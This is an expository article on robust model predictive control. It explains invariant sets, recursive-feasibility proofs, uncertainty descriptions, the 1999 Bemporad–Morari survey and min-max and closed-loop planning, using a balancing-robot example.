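# Robust Model Predictive Control and Safety Guarantees for Vehicles and Robots

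## Predictive control and what a robust guarantee states

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control in which a computer plans a short stretch of the future, carries out only the first step of the plan, and then plans again from the state the system has actually reached. Process engineers adopted it in the 1970s, and engineers now also use it for vehicles and mobile robots. Its main attraction is that the designer can write limits directly into the planning problem, such as a motor's maximum torque, the edges of a lane, or the temperature a reactor must not exceed.

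Robust MPC adds a proof that the controlled system stays within its limits for every disturbance or model error in a set the designer specifies in advance. Such a proof matters most where a single violation can cause a collision. It is easy to misread because it holds only under conditions that casual summaries tend to omit.

### The control loop

Control engineers describe a system by its *state*, the list of numbers that determines how it will respond to future commands. For a car this might be position, heading and speed. The *input* is whatever the controller can set, such as steering angle and brake force. With x for the state now, u for the input, w for an unknown disturbance and x⁺ for the state one sampling interval later, a model has the form

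x⁺ = f(x, u, w).

The *nominal model* is the same equation with all disturbances and model errors at zero. Ordinary MPC predicts with the nominal model, in a loop that Cannon (2023), in *C21 Model Predictive Control*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, divides into prediction, optimisation and "receding horizon" implementation:

1. Measure the current state x.
2. Find planned inputs v(0), v(1), …, v(N−1) for the next N steps that minimise a predicted cost while the planned states z(0), z(1), …, z(N) and the inputs stay within their limits. N is the *horizon*.
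3. Apply v(0) to the real system and discard the rest of the plan.
4. One interval later, go back to step 1, with the horizon now reaching one step further into the future.

The *cost* is the sum ℓ(z(0), v(0)) + … + ℓ(z(N−1), v(N−1)) + F(z(N)). The stage cost ℓ usually adds squared distance from a target and squared control effort. The terminal cost F accounts for what happens after the horizon. If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, step 2 is a quadratic program, which existing solvers handle quickly and reliably. Cannon gives a solution time of about 2 milliseconds for a problem with 10 variables and 100 constraints on a quad-core computer. Problems with nonlinear models typically take orders of magnitude longer, and the solver may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

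Each plan is a fixed list of inputs, and the feedback comes from replanning. In their widely used textbook *Model Predictive Control*, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) work through a small example, the system x⁺ = x + u with inputs between −1 and 1 and a two-step horizon. Solving the planning problem for every possible state gives the rule u = −0.6x, clipped at ±1. So the loop amounts to a fixed rule from states to inputs. For larger systems nobody can tabulate that rule, and MPC computes its value only at the current state.

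A *hard limit* must always hold. If no plan can meet it, the optimisation has no solution and the computer has no input to apply. A *soft limit* may be violated, but the violation adds a penalty to the objective. Guarantees concern hard limits. The course page *Recursive feasibility* shows a simulation whose printed states turn into "not a number" when the optimisation has no solution. To show why this matters, the page gives the example of an MPC controller inside a car's anti-lock brakes or stability control.

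### A small system, and some sets

One system with a single state is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1.

For example, x can represent the lean of a balancing robot, scaled so that the maximum permitted lean is 1. Without control, the lean grows by a fifth at each step. Gusts and model errors together change it by at most 0.1 per step in either direction. The motor is strong enough that an input of −1 reduces the lean from 1 to 0.2 in one step, or to 0.3 under the worst disturbance.

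X is the set of permitted states and U is the set of permitted inputs, both [−1, 1] here. The *uncertainty set* W, here [−0.1, 0.1], is the stated set of disturbances or models for which a guarantee holds. Rawlings and colleagues write that uncertainty may include outside disturbances, unknown parameters, errors in the measured state, and fast dynamics that the modeller left out. When parameters are unknown, the set contains models instead of disturbances, for example all weighted averages of a finite list of linear models.

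A set is *invariant* under a given controller if the nominal system, once inside, never leaves. It is a *robust invariant set* if the real system never leaves, whatever disturbance in W occurs. The difference shows up at once in the example:

- Under u = −0.2x the nominal lean stays exactly where it is, since 1.2x − 0.2x = x. So X is invariant. It is not robust invariant, because from x = 1 a disturbance of 0.1 leads to 1.1.
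- Under u = −0.7x the next state is 0.5x + w, which from anywhere in X is at most 0.6 in size. So X is robust invariant. The much smaller set |x| ≤ 0.2 is too, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2.

Robust MPC repeatedly uses two operations on sets. The *set sum* A ⊕ B contains every a + b with a in A and b in B. The *set difference* A ⊖ B contains every point that stays in A no matter which element of B is added to it. If the nominal model predicts a next state of 1, the real state may land anywhere in {1} ⊕ W = [0.9, 1.1]. If the real state must land in X, the prediction has to lie in X ⊖ W = [−0.9, 0.9]. Adding B to A ⊖ B does not always recover A. For example, if A is a square and B is a small disc, the result is a square with rounded corners.

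### Why the nominal plan never runs out

A finite horizon has an obvious weakness. A plan can respect every limit for N steps and still end with a car one metre from a wall at full speed. The usual cure is a *terminal set* T in which each plan must end, chosen so that a known terminal controller κ can keep the system safe from there. For every state z in T, three conditions must hold:

- z lies in X.
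- The input κ(z) lies in U.
- The next nominal state f(z, κ(z), 0) lies in T again.

For a linear system, the designer can compute T beforehand. Cannon takes T to be the set of all states from which the terminal controller would respect the limits forever, and shows that checking a finite number of steps is enough. In a two-state example with a limit on the input, the set stops shrinking once the check reaches four steps ahead. For the balancing robot, κ(z) = −0.7z with T = X meets all three conditions.

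With T in place, the optimisation has *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if it has a solution now, it has one at every later step. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025) gives the full proof for mobile robots. In discrete time, the proof is as follows.

1. Suppose the optimisation at the current state has the solution v(0), …, v(N−1), with planned states z(0), …, z(N). All of them respect the limits, and z(N) lies in T.
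2. The controller applies v(0). The model is exact and there is no disturbance, so the next measured state is z(1).
3. Drop v(0), shift the remaining inputs forward, and append the terminal controller's input. The new candidate plan is v(1), …, v(N−1), κ(z(N)).
4. From z(1), this candidate leads through z(2), …, z(N) to f(z(N), κ(z(N)), 0). The old part respects the limits because it did so in the old plan. The appended input lies in U and the new end state lies in T, by the conditions on T.
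5. So the new optimisation has at least one solution. The same argument applies at the next step, and at every step after that.

The proof only requires that the candidate exist. The computer does not have to use it, and will usually find a solution with a lower objective value. Benders and colleagues recommend the candidate as a starting guess for the solver.

It also yields stability if, inside T, the terminal controller lowers F at each step by at least the stage cost. The candidate's cost is then at most the old plan's cost minus the stage cost of the step just taken, and the new optimal cost is no higher than the candidate's. The optimal cost therefore keeps falling, and with a suitable stage cost the state converges to the target.

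### Where a disturbance breaks the proof

Step 2 can fail under an additive disturbance because the measured state is then z(1) + w, while the shifted inputs were planned from z(1). In the balancing robot, the error grows by 20% per step, so a disturbance of 0.1 leads to an error of 0.12 after one step, 0.144 after two and 0.173 after three. The candidate may then break a limit along the way or miss the terminal set.

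Sometimes the proof fails even though a feasible plan still exists. Suppose the plan was to move the state to 0.9 and then, with an input of −0.08, to 1.0. A disturbance of 0.1 moves the state to 1.0 instead of 0.9. That is still permitted, but the old input of −0.08 would now lead to 1.12, which is not, so the candidate plan fails. The optimiser can find another plan, for instance one that starts with −0.2.

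The problem is worse when the cost function favours operation at a limit, as is common in industry. Nikolaou, in *Model Predictive Controllers*, suggests that the 1973 energy crisis pushed refineries and petrochemical plants to run close to their constraints because they used energy efficiently there. If the robot has the stage cost (x − 1)² + (u + 0.2)², the best plan from x = 1 is to hold the lean at 1 with u = −0.2 forever, at zero cost. This plan satisfies the constraint in the nominal model, since 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. But a single disturbance of 0.1 pushes the real state to 1.1, which breaks the limit, and the next optimisation has no solution because its first state lies outside X.

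The plan failed because it left no room between the predicted state and the limit. The motor was strong enough, since an input of −1 would take the robot from 1.1 back to 0.32, and the terminal set X is robust invariant under the terminal controller u = −0.7x. Leaving room for one step of disturbance requires the nominal next state to lie in X ⊖ W, which at x = 1 means an input of −0.3 or lower. Robust MPC leaves such room over the whole horizon, which restores the proof. It most often does this with a tube, a sequence of sets around the plan that contains every possible real trajectory.

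Disturbances can invalidate step 2 and what follows from it, and so can estimation errors, changing constraints and incomplete solves, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists as cases that need further analysis. Changing constraints matter a great deal for mobile robots because, if an obstacle moves, the old plan may cross space that is no longer free. Benders and colleagues note that any safety proof must then assume something about how the obstacle can move.

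### The guarantee, with its quantifiers

A robust guarantee for MPC has this form:

> If the optimisation has a solution at time 0, then for every disturbance sequence w(0), w(1), w(2), … with each w(k) in W, and at every time k ≥ 0, the optimisation has a solution, x(k) lies in X and u(k) lies in U.

*Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves a theorem of this kind for nonlinear systems. *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves a variant in which the controller replans only every M steps and the limits still hold at each step in between.

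A guarantee that holds "for every disturbance sequence" covers even a gust that always blows in the worst direction at the worst moment. It does not depend on how likely each sequence is, so a disturbance that will practically never occur counts as much as one that occurs daily.

The order of the quantifiers also matters, because one control law, fixed beforehand, has to cope with every disturbance sequence without advance knowledge of w. That is much harder than finding a suitable input for each disturbance once it is known. Suppose the robot had to keep |x| ≤ 0.05. If the controller knew w in advance, it could choose u = −1.2x − w and keep the lean at zero. Without that knowledge, no controller can meet the limit, because the disturbance alone spreads the next state over an interval of width 0.2, and the permitted interval is only 0.1 wide.

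A guarantee that holds "at every time" extends indefinitely, beyond the N steps of any single plan. In a discrete-time model, it covers only the sampling instants, so the system's behavior between samples needs a separate argument.

The guarantee applies only to certain starting states. In the nominal case, Cannon characterises these as the states from which some plan reaches the terminal set within N steps while respecting the limits. A longer horizon enlarges this region but requires more computation. In the robust case, the plan must also leave room for the disturbances.

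The proof assumes that every real disturbance lies in W, and no theorem can check that the designer chose W well. Rawlings and colleagues warn that the controlled systems are "robust only to the specified uncertainties". If the robot's nominal next state is 0.9 and the disturbance is 0.11, the lean reaches 1.01 and breaks the limit. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under large disturbances* (2022) notes that a robust design built on a known disturbance bound cannot in general account for outliers. If disturbances have no bound, designers usually cannot guarantee hard state limits, so they turn to chance constraints, which are limits that the system may break with at most a stated probability.

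The larger W is, the less room the controller has for planning. With disturbances up to 0.8, the robot's nominal next state must lie within ±0.2, and from x = 1 the only input that achieves this is full power. If disturbances can exceed 0.8, no controller can give the guarantee for the whole of X. *Conservatism* is the loss of performance or permitted operation caused by guarding against more than is necessary, and much of the research on robust MPC is about reducing it.

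### Limits, stability and performance

Engineers use "robust" for at least three properties, and a controller can have one without another. One is *robust constraint satisfaction*, which means the system stays within all limits for every disturbance or model in the uncertainty set.

*Robust stability* concerns where the state goes. Under a persistent disturbance, the state cannot settle exactly on the target, so the usual requirement, called input-to-state stability, is a bound on its distance from the target. The bound has one part that depends on the starting state and fades with time, and another that grows with the largest disturbance. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* treats input-to-state stability as a separate result from feasibility and constraint satisfaction.

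Respecting the limits does not guarantee stability, even without a disturbance. Cannon simulates a two-state system with a limit only on the input and a horizon of two steps. The system settles from the starting state (0.5, −0.5) but diverges from (0.8, −0.8), even though the optimisation has a solution at every step.

*Robust performance* means that the cost, or another measure of quality, stays below a stated level for every disturbance in W. Four simple control laws for the balancing robot, with upright as the target, show that a controller can have some of these properties without the others.

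| Control law | Next state | Limits hold for every disturbance | Robustly stable about x = 0 | Largest possible lean in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.25x | 0.95x + w | no | yes | 2 |
| u = 0.9 − 1.2x, starting between 0.8 and 1 | 0.9 + w | yes | no | 1 |
| u = −0.4x | 0.8x + w | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| u = −0.7x | 0.5x + w | yes | yes | 0.2 |

The law u = −0.25x is stable, but under it a steady push of 0.1 carries an initially upright robot past the limit at the fourteenth step. The law u = 0.9 − 1.2x keeps the robot within the limit but never brings it upright. The laws u = −0.4x and u = −0.7x are both safe and stable but differ in performance, with the worst long-run lean 2.5 times as large under u = −0.4x.

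In MPC the designer can choose the performance objective separately from the limits. Rawlings and colleagues describe three choices for the cost when disturbances are present: its value with no disturbance, its average, or its maximum over all disturbances in W. A controller can minimise the no-disturbance cost and still enforce the limits for every disturbance in W. Safety is then proven, but performance under unfavourable disturbances may be well short of the best achievable.

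## The 1999 survey by Bemporad and Morari and the surveys that followed

By the late 1990s MPC was routine in refineries and chemical plants, but theorists had only recently proved that it is stable when the model is exact. In *Robust model predictive control*, a twenty-page survey, Bemporad and Morari (1999) address the harder case of an inaccurate model. They compare ways of describing what a model leaves out, set out the choices a designer then faces, and end with a blunt assessment of the field, including their own methods.

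### From refineries to stability proofs

Camacho's 2015 conference talk, *Robust MPC design, Future and Practical Applications*, traces model predictive control (MPC) back to Kalman's work on optimal control in 1960 and a 1963 proposal by Propoi to compute inputs by linear programming. Richalet and colleagues published an industrial version in 1976 and 1978, which reportedly gained $150,000 a year by raising the flow rate through one distillation column. Cutler and Ramaker published dynamic matrix control in 1979. In 1983, Cutler and colleagues added quadratic programming, which most linear MPC still uses.

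These early controllers made predictions using an *impulse response*, the output that follows one brief pulse of input, or a *step response*, the output that follows a lasting change. Plant engineers could measure either one by moving a valve and recording the output. A controller that holds the process steadier can also increase profit by running it closer to its most profitable limits. According to Camacho, the oil company Repsol reported that new MPC installations paid for themselves in two to six months.

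According to Nikolaou, almost two decades passed between the first successful applications of MPC and a rigorous stability proof for MPC with constraints. In 1988 Keerthi and Gilbert showed that the optimal cost falls at every step if the horizon is infinite, but no computer can handle an infinite horizon directly. Clarke and Scattolini (1991) instead used a finite horizon and required the plan to end exactly at the target. Michalska and Mayne (1993) relaxed this requirement to a region around the target, the terminal set of the previous section. Morari thought that another 1993 proof, by Rawlings and Muske, had removed a partly psychological barrier, because people had not even tried before.

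The work described so far assumed that the model was correct. The 1999 survey starts with the same class of systems, linear and time-invariant with constraints, but allows for errors in the model.

### Five descriptions of uncertainty

The designer first has to choose a kind of uncertainty set. Bemporad and Morari compare five. The simple calculations below show where each one is weak.

**Intervals on the impulse or step response.** The output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and each weight lies in an interval:

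y(t) = h(0)u(t) + h(1)u(t−1) + … + h(N)u(t−N), with h⁻(k) ≤ h(k) ≤ h⁺(k).

This suits the models that plants already had, but the intervals don't capture how the weights depend on each other. Suppose there are twenty weights, each uncertain by ±0.05. After a lasting unit change of input, the output settles at the sum of the weights, so the intervals allow the final level to vary by ±1, even though the operators may know it almost exactly from years of steady running. Putting intervals of ±0.05 on the step response instead limits the error in the final level to 0.05. But each weight is the difference between two neighbouring values of the step response, so it can now be off by 0.1, and the set includes plants whose output zigzags from sample to sample. The controller has to guard against those plants even if nobody thinks the real plant behaves that way. Neither version works for an unstable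 system such as the balancing robot of the previous section, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, because its response to a pulse grows by a fifth at each step instead of dying out.

**Structured feedback uncertainty.** Here a known linear system is connected to an unknown block Δ:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ep, q = Cx + Du, p = Δq.

The block Δ takes the signal q as input and outputs p. It consists of smaller blocks, one for each source of uncertainty, each with a gain of at most 1. For example, if the robot's growth factor lies between 1.1 and 1.3, the model is x⁺ = 1.2x + u + 0.1p, with q = x and Δ a number between −1 and 1. A block can also be a dynamic system, such as a flexing arm or a slow motor, which makes this description popular in the wider field of robust control.

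Hard limits apply at each instant, but the gain of a dynamic block limits only accumulated energy, meaning that the sum of p² up to any time cannot exceed the sum of q². If q equals 1 for 25 steps, that bound alone allows p to stay at zero for 24 steps and then jump to 5. A designer who relies on it has to leave a large margin from the hard limits.

**A finite list of models.** The real system is one of (A₁, B₁), …, (Aₙ, Bₙ). This is natural for a robot whose gripper is either empty or holding a standard load. The guarantee does not cover anything between the listed models, and the gap can matter. Suppose that under some fixed controller two listed models have the closed-loop matrices

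[0.5 2; 0 0.5] and [0.5 0; 2 0.5],

with a semicolon between rows. Both are stable. A system halfway between them has the matrix [0.5 1; 1 0.5], and from the state (1, 1) it moves to (1.5, 1.5), then to (2.25, 2.25), and so on without limit.

**Polytopic uncertainty.** The model may be any weighted average of the listed ones:

[A(t) B(t)] = λ₁(t)[A₁ B₁] + … + λₘ(t)[Aₘ Bₘ], with every λᵢ(t) ≥ 0 and λ₁(t) + … + λₘ(t) = 1.

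Including all weighted averages of the listed models closes the gap between them, and for many conditions it is enough to check the corners, which are the listed models themselves. The description can also cover a nonlinear system if its behaviour always stays within these averages. However, the weights may change arbitrarily at every step, so a payload of unknown but constant mass is treated like one whose mass changes abruptly, which adds conservatism. The number of corners also grows quickly. Ten independent parameters, each in its own interval, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners.

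**Bounded disturbances.** The model is fixed and everything unknown enters through an added term:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Hw, with w in W.

This description is the easiest to compute with, and it is the main setting of a much later survey, *Polyhedral Control Design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2024). Its weakness is that it treats model error as independent of the state. Suppose the robot again has a growth factor between 1.1 and 1.3, but there are no gusts. The error is then at most 0.1|x|, so it disappears when the robot is upright. But W has to cover the worst case within the limits, which is ±0.1 at a lean of 1. Under u = −0.7x, each step multiplies the real lean by a factor between 0.4 and 0.6, so the lean goes to zero. From the bounded-disturbance description, one can prove only that the lean ends up within 0.2 of upright.

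### Four design questions

Bemporad and Morari identify four choices that remain once the designer has chosen an uncertainty set. The methods they review differ mainly in these choices.

1. *Should the controller minimise the nominal or the worst-case cost?* Campo and Morari chose the worst case in 1987, in the first robust MPC algorithm. For impulse-response models with interval weights, and a cost based on the largest predicted error, they reduced each optimisation to a linear program of moderate size. Later work showed that the algorithm does not guarantee robust stability. Nothing in it forces the worst-case cost to fall from one step to the next.

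2. *Should the limits hold for the nominal prediction or for every model and disturbance in the set?* This choice is independent of the first. How hard it is to enforce robust limits depends on the uncertainty description. With bounded disturbances and a linear model, the spread of possible states around the prediction does not depend on the plan, so the designer can work out the necessary room in advance. If A and B are uncertain, the spread depends on the planned states and inputs, and the computer has to find the plan and the room for it together.

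3. *Should the prediction be open-loop or closed-loop?* An open-loop prediction fixes all future inputs now, and a closed-loop prediction counts on future inputs reacting to future measurements. This is the subject that the survey treats at greatest length. It was new then: Lee and Yu had published on it in 1997, and Scokaert and Mayne in 1998.

4. *How does the controller secure stability?* The designer can do it indirectly, through the choice of cost and uncertainty set, or directly, by adding a constraint for that purpose.

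Kothare, Balakrishnan and Morari took the indirect route in 1996. At each step their controller computes a feedback gain F and a matrix P such that, for every corner i of a polytopic set,

(Aᵢ + BᵢF)ᵀ P (Aᵢ + BᵢF) − P ≤ −(Q + FᵀRF).

Here Q and R weight the state and input in the cost. The matrix inequality means that xᵀPx falls at each step by at least the stage cost, whichever model in the set applies. Summing over all future steps shows that xᵀPx is an upper bound on the worst-case infinite-horizon cost, and the controller chooses F and P to minimize this bound.

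The direct route is a *contraction constraint*. It requires the next state to be smaller than the present one by a fixed factor, for every model in the set:

‖x(t+1)‖ ≤ λ‖x(t)‖, with λ < 1.

Stability then follows immediately, but the system may reach the target by a path with a higher objective value, because the state would briefly grow along the better one.

### The verdict, and what became of the agenda

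Bemporad and Morari concluded that "none of the methods presented is suitable for use in industry", except perhaps in very special situations. They thought the methods could hardly compete with an ordinary MPC controller tuned by exhaustive simulation over a range of operating conditions. Choosing a robust method and getting it to work took a lot of experience, even in a simulated case study. Morari had himself co-written both the 1987 and the 1996 algorithms.

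They then listed topics for research. In the 25 years since, theorists have dealt with some of them thoroughly and made little progress on others.

**Stability without forced contraction** is largely solved for linear systems. In 1999 Bemporad and Morari objected that constraints forcing the state to contract guarantee stability but reduce performance, and that the usual quadratic measures of the state's size make the loss worse. In 2000 Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert published *Constrained model predictive control*, which unified the scattered stability proofs under common conditions on the terminal set, cost and controller. *The Role of Theory in Control Practice* (2013), a talk on what industry gained from such results, calls it the most cited article in *Automatica*.

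Camacho gives the robust version, in which the conditions on the terminal set and terminal cost must hold for every possible value of the uncertainty. The state can grow temporarily.

Bemporad and Morari also asked for something more general than quadratic functions. The level sets of a quadratic function are ellipsoids, which fit badly into limits with flat faces. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, but in ten dimensions a ball fills only about 0.25% of the cube. Houska and colleagues review methods that use flat-sided sets instead and find suitable functions by solving a single convex optimisation problem, the kind in which every local optimum is global. But in high dimensions, describing these sets can take many corners or faces. A ten-dimensional cube has only 20 faces but 1,024 corners, and the number of faces needed to approximate a general convex set usually grows exponentially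 with the dimension.

The value of closed-loop prediction was only partly understood in 1999 but is no longer in serious doubt. According to *Feedback min-max model predictive control*, the open-loop form is generally too conservative and often severely underestimates what the system can do. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) agree in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explaining that an open-loop prediction leaves out the feedback that will counteract the noise in reality.

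The remaining problem is computation. The exact method plans a separate response to every extreme disturbance sequence, and Houska and colleagues point out that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. For the balancing robot, with two extreme disturbances at each step and a horizon of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. Other methods need less computation, including one whose optimization problem grows only with the square of the horizon. They all restrict the shape of the sets, the form of the feedback, or both, so they can reject a safe plan.

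**The link between specifications and tuning** remains weak. An engineer wants the system to settle within ten seconds and overshoot by no more than 5%, but has to set weights and a horizon length instead. Bemporad and Morari wanted rules for translating such specifications into tuning parameters, first for exact models and then for uncertain ones. Reiter and colleagues still report that designers often choose the terminal cost heuristically or with only stability in mind. *An outlook on robust model predictive control algorithms* (Saltık, Özkan and colleagues, 2018) focuses largely on closed-loop performance and computational load, and compares algorithms on both in simulation.

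More recently, researchers have started to learn the controller's settings from closed-loop performance data. *Fusion of Machine Learning and MPC under Uncertainty* (Mesbah, Wabersich and colleagues, 2022) includes this approach as one of four lines of work. Learning can find good weights for the plant or simulator that supplied the data, but it does not provide the general rule that practitioners lacked in 1999.

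Most methods in the 1999 survey assume that the controller can measure the whole state. Bemporad and Morari asked what happens when an algorithm called an observer estimates the state from partial measurements instead. This problem has received a good deal of attention, and Houska and colleagues list several extensions of set-based MPC that address it.

**The optimisation may have no solution** if a higher-level system or an operator gives the controller targets and limits that it cannot meet together. The standard remedy is to make the limits soft, which means penalising violations instead of forbidding them. Reiter and colleagues explain that if the penalty is of a suitable kind and large enough, the controller still respects every limit when that is possible and otherwise minimises the violation. Bemporad and Morari wanted methods that also respect an order of priority among the limits.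 With a single sum of penalties, how well the controller follows that order depends on the weights the designer chooses.

Researchers had hardly studied **behaviour under disturbances**, other than through the cost function itself. Input-to-state stability, the distance bound from the previous section, filled part of this gap. Camacho cites results showing that stable MPC has this property under mild conditions such as a continuous model, even if the designer made no provision for disturbances. These results are reassuring for small disturbances away from the limits, but they don't help a robot whose best nominal plan is to stay exactly at its maximum lean.

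### Whether industry came round

Ordinary MPC kept spreading, but robust MPC did not. Camacho counted more than 30,000 industrial applications of MPC in 2015, and the number seemed to be doubling about every four years. Very few applications of worst-case MPC had been reported, and none of them used closed-loop prediction on a real process. Camacho also presented a poll by a committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control, in which 18 of 23 respondents rated MPC as having high impact. Only 3 gave robust control in general that rating, and 10 said it had low impact or none.

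So for process plants, the 1999 verdict still seemed about right sixteen years later, though there were exceptions at research sites. At a solar plant near Almería in Spain, the controller has to keep oil that flows past curved mirrors close to a target temperature. Camacho describes how engineers compared a simple first-order model with a large set of plant data, found a maximum error of about 2.7 °C, and used the comparison to set W. They then controlled the plant with a robust MPC scheme that tightens the limits.

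One proposed reason for the low uptake of robust MPC is its complexity. Mayne, a major contributor to the theory, reviewed the field in *Model predictive control: Recent developments and future promise* (2014). In *Robust and Stochastic MPC* (2015), he drew on that review and on an account of industrial practice to argue that some proposals were too complex for process plants. Houska and colleagues reply that newer, faster formulations meet part of this objection. This is a fair point about computing time, but plant managers still need an uncertainty set and evidence that a robust controller earns more than a well-tuned ordinary one.

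The field has expanded beyond process control, which dominated a 1998 workshop on nonlinear MPC, according to *The Role of Theory in Control Practice*. The 19 papers in a more recent journal collection, *Special Issue on Model Predictive Control under Disturbances and Uncertainties*, include work on car suspensions, autonomous drifting and soft robot arms as well as solar fields. Several use data to build their predictions, and sometimes their uncertainty sets.

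Learning from data is the largest addition to the 1999 agenda. Reiter and colleagues compare MPC with reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. Engineers tend to use MPC where data are scarce and a good model exists, and reinforcement learning where they can generate large amounts of data, usually in a simulator. Safety is a weakness of reinforcement learning and a main reason for combining it with MPC, which can guarantee that the system stays within its limits. That guarantee still depends on a particular model of the environment, so a designer who adds MPC to a learned controller has to choose an uncertainty set, as refinery engineers did in 1999.

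## Planning against the worst case with feedback in the prediction

One way to plan against an uncertainty set is *min-max* optimisation, which chooses the plan with the lowest cost under the worst disturbances and model errors in the set. This alone does not guarantee that the system settles. If each plan is a fixed list of inputs, min-max can also reject every plan in situations that the real controller would handle easily, because the plans ignore how the controller will react to later measurements. Since the late 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to include those reactions in the plan while keeping the optimisation small enough to solve in time.

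### Min-max MPC and its missing stability proof

Control theorists studied worst-case control of constrained systems as early as the 1960s, according to Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program*. Campo and Morari's 1987 controller, the first in robust MPC, solves this problem at every step:

min over u(0), …, u(N−1) of [ max over all models in the set of the predicted cost ].

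For the impulse-response models with interval weights that it uses, the inner maximum has a simple form. If the weight h(k) lies within δ(k) of its central value, the largest possible distance between the output y(t) and its target r is

|ŷ(t) − r| + δ(0)|u(t)| + δ(1)|u(t−1)| + …,

where ŷ is the prediction from the central values. The expression is piecewise linear in the inputs, which is why a linear program is enough. It also shows how min-max control becomes cautious: each uncertain weight acts as a penalty on the size of an input.

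The optimal value is a bound on the cost of the current plan, provided that the controller carries that plan out to the end. MPC discards the plan after one step, and the bound for the next plan may be higher. With an exact model this can already happen if the horizon is short and there is no terminal set. Uncertainty adds another cause, which two stable matrices from the previous section illustrate:

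A₁ = [0.5 2; 0 0.5] and A₂ = [0.5 0; 2 0.5].

Suppose the real system always follows the same model, either A₁ or A₂, and the planner therefore predicts with each model separately. From the state (0, 1), A₁ leads to (2, 0.5) and then (2, 0.25), while A₂ leads to (0, 0.5) and then (0, 0.25). No entry exceeds 2. If A₁ is the true model, the next measurement is (2, 0.5). The planner then predicts from this state with both models, and A₂ gives (1, 4.25). The largest predicted entry rises from 2 to 4.25, even though the system followed one of the original predictions exactly. This happens because the new worst case is a step under A₁ followed by a step under A₂, and the first plan did not include that combination.

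A rise in the worst-case cost invalidates the usual stability proof but does not prove instability. However, Bemporad and Morari's survey reports a counterexample by Zheng in which the Campo–Morari controller is not robustly stable. One fix is to let the model change at every prediction step, so that the first plan already includes the mixed sequences, and to add a robust terminal set and a matching terminal cost. This makes the controller more conservative if the real model is constant.

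Ramírez, Alamo and colleagues (2006) write in *Min-Max MPC based on a computationally efficient upper bound* that the computational burden of min-max controllers limits their use in industry. They replace the exact worst-case cost with an upper bound that takes less computation.

### What a fixed list of inputs cannot do

The balancing robot, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with all limits at 1 and gusts of at most 0.1, shows how much an open-loop prediction gives away. If the planner fixes all inputs in advance, they shift every possible trajectory by the same amount and do nothing to the spread between trajectories. After k steps, the real lean can differ from the planned lean by up to

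0.1 × (1 + 1.2 + … + 1.2ᵏ⁻¹) = 0.5 × (1.2ᵏ − 1).

This is 0.99 after six steps, 1.29 after seven and 2.60 after ten. At a horizon of six, the plan must therefore end within 0.01 of upright. A longer horizon normally helps, but from seven steps on it makes this problem unsolvable, because no input sequence keeps the lean within 1 for every disturbance, even if the robot starts perfectly upright.

If the prediction includes the feedback law u = −0.7x + v, where v is the planned part, the deviation from the plan follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w and its size never exceeds 0.2, however long the horizon. The feedback needs at most 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of the motor's power to correct this deviation, which leaves ±0.86 for the rest of the input, enough for a plan to exist.

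The real robot is the same in both calculations. An open-loop planner also measures the lean at every step and corrects it, but its predictions assume that it won't. The difference lies in the order of the choices. An open-loop planner solves

min over u(0), u(1), … of max over w(0), w(1), …,

and a closed-loop planner solves

min over u(0) of max over w(0) of min over u(1) of max over w(1), and so on.

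In the closed-loop version, u(1) may depend on the effect of w(0). The plan becomes a *policy*, which consists of one input to apply now and a sequence of functions, μ₁(x), μ₂(x), …, that give the later inputs for whatever states occur, instead of a list of numbers. There are infinitely many functions to choose from, so no computer can search all policies directly. Every practical method either exploits special structure or restricts the functions it considers. The simplest restriction is to fix the feedback gain beforehand, as with −0.7 above, which leads to the tubes of the next section.

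### Exact answers: dynamic programming and disturbance trees

Dynamic programming solves the closed-loop problem backwards from the end of the horizon. It takes the model, the limits, the set W, a terminal set and a cost. For each state one step before the end, it finds the input with the lowest worst-case cost and records that input and its cost. It then uses the recorded costs to do the same for each state two steps before the end, and continues back to the present.

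If the robot's terminal set is |x| ≤ 0.2, the input one step earlier must bring the nominal lean within 0.1 of upright to leave room for the gust. With full power, this is possible from any lean up to (0.1 + 1)/1.2 ≈ 0.92. Two steps earlier, the nominal lean only has to come within 0.82 of upright, which is possible from every permitted state, so a two-step policy can always reach the terminal set. A two-step open-loop plan can't guarantee this from any state, because its spread of ±0.22 is wider than the terminal set.

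The result is exact, and the controller only has to look up the stored law while it runs. Kerrigan and Maciejowski explain that for linear models with piecewise linear stage costs, the law is piecewise affine, meaning that the state space divides into regions, each with its own formula Kx + c. The difficulty is the size of the table, which at 100 values per state variable has 10,000 entries for two variables and a trillion for six.

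Scokaert and Mayne avoided the table in 1998 by planning only from the current state. Their method considers only the extreme disturbances, the corners of W, which is enough when the model is linear and the limits and cost are convex. The planner builds a tree that branches at every step into one child for each corner, and chooses a separate input at every node. Disturbance sequences that have been identical so far share a node and therefore an input. This *causality constraint* stops the plan from using knowledge of future gusts.

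To see why checking the corners is enough, suppose the plan has two options for the robot's second input, one for a gust of +0.1 and one for a gust of −0.1. If the actual gust is 0.04, which equals 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.1), the controller can apply 70% of the first input plus 30% of the second. Because the model is linear, the resulting state is the same mixture of two states that the plan has already checked. If the limits are convex, a mixture of two permitted states is also permitted.

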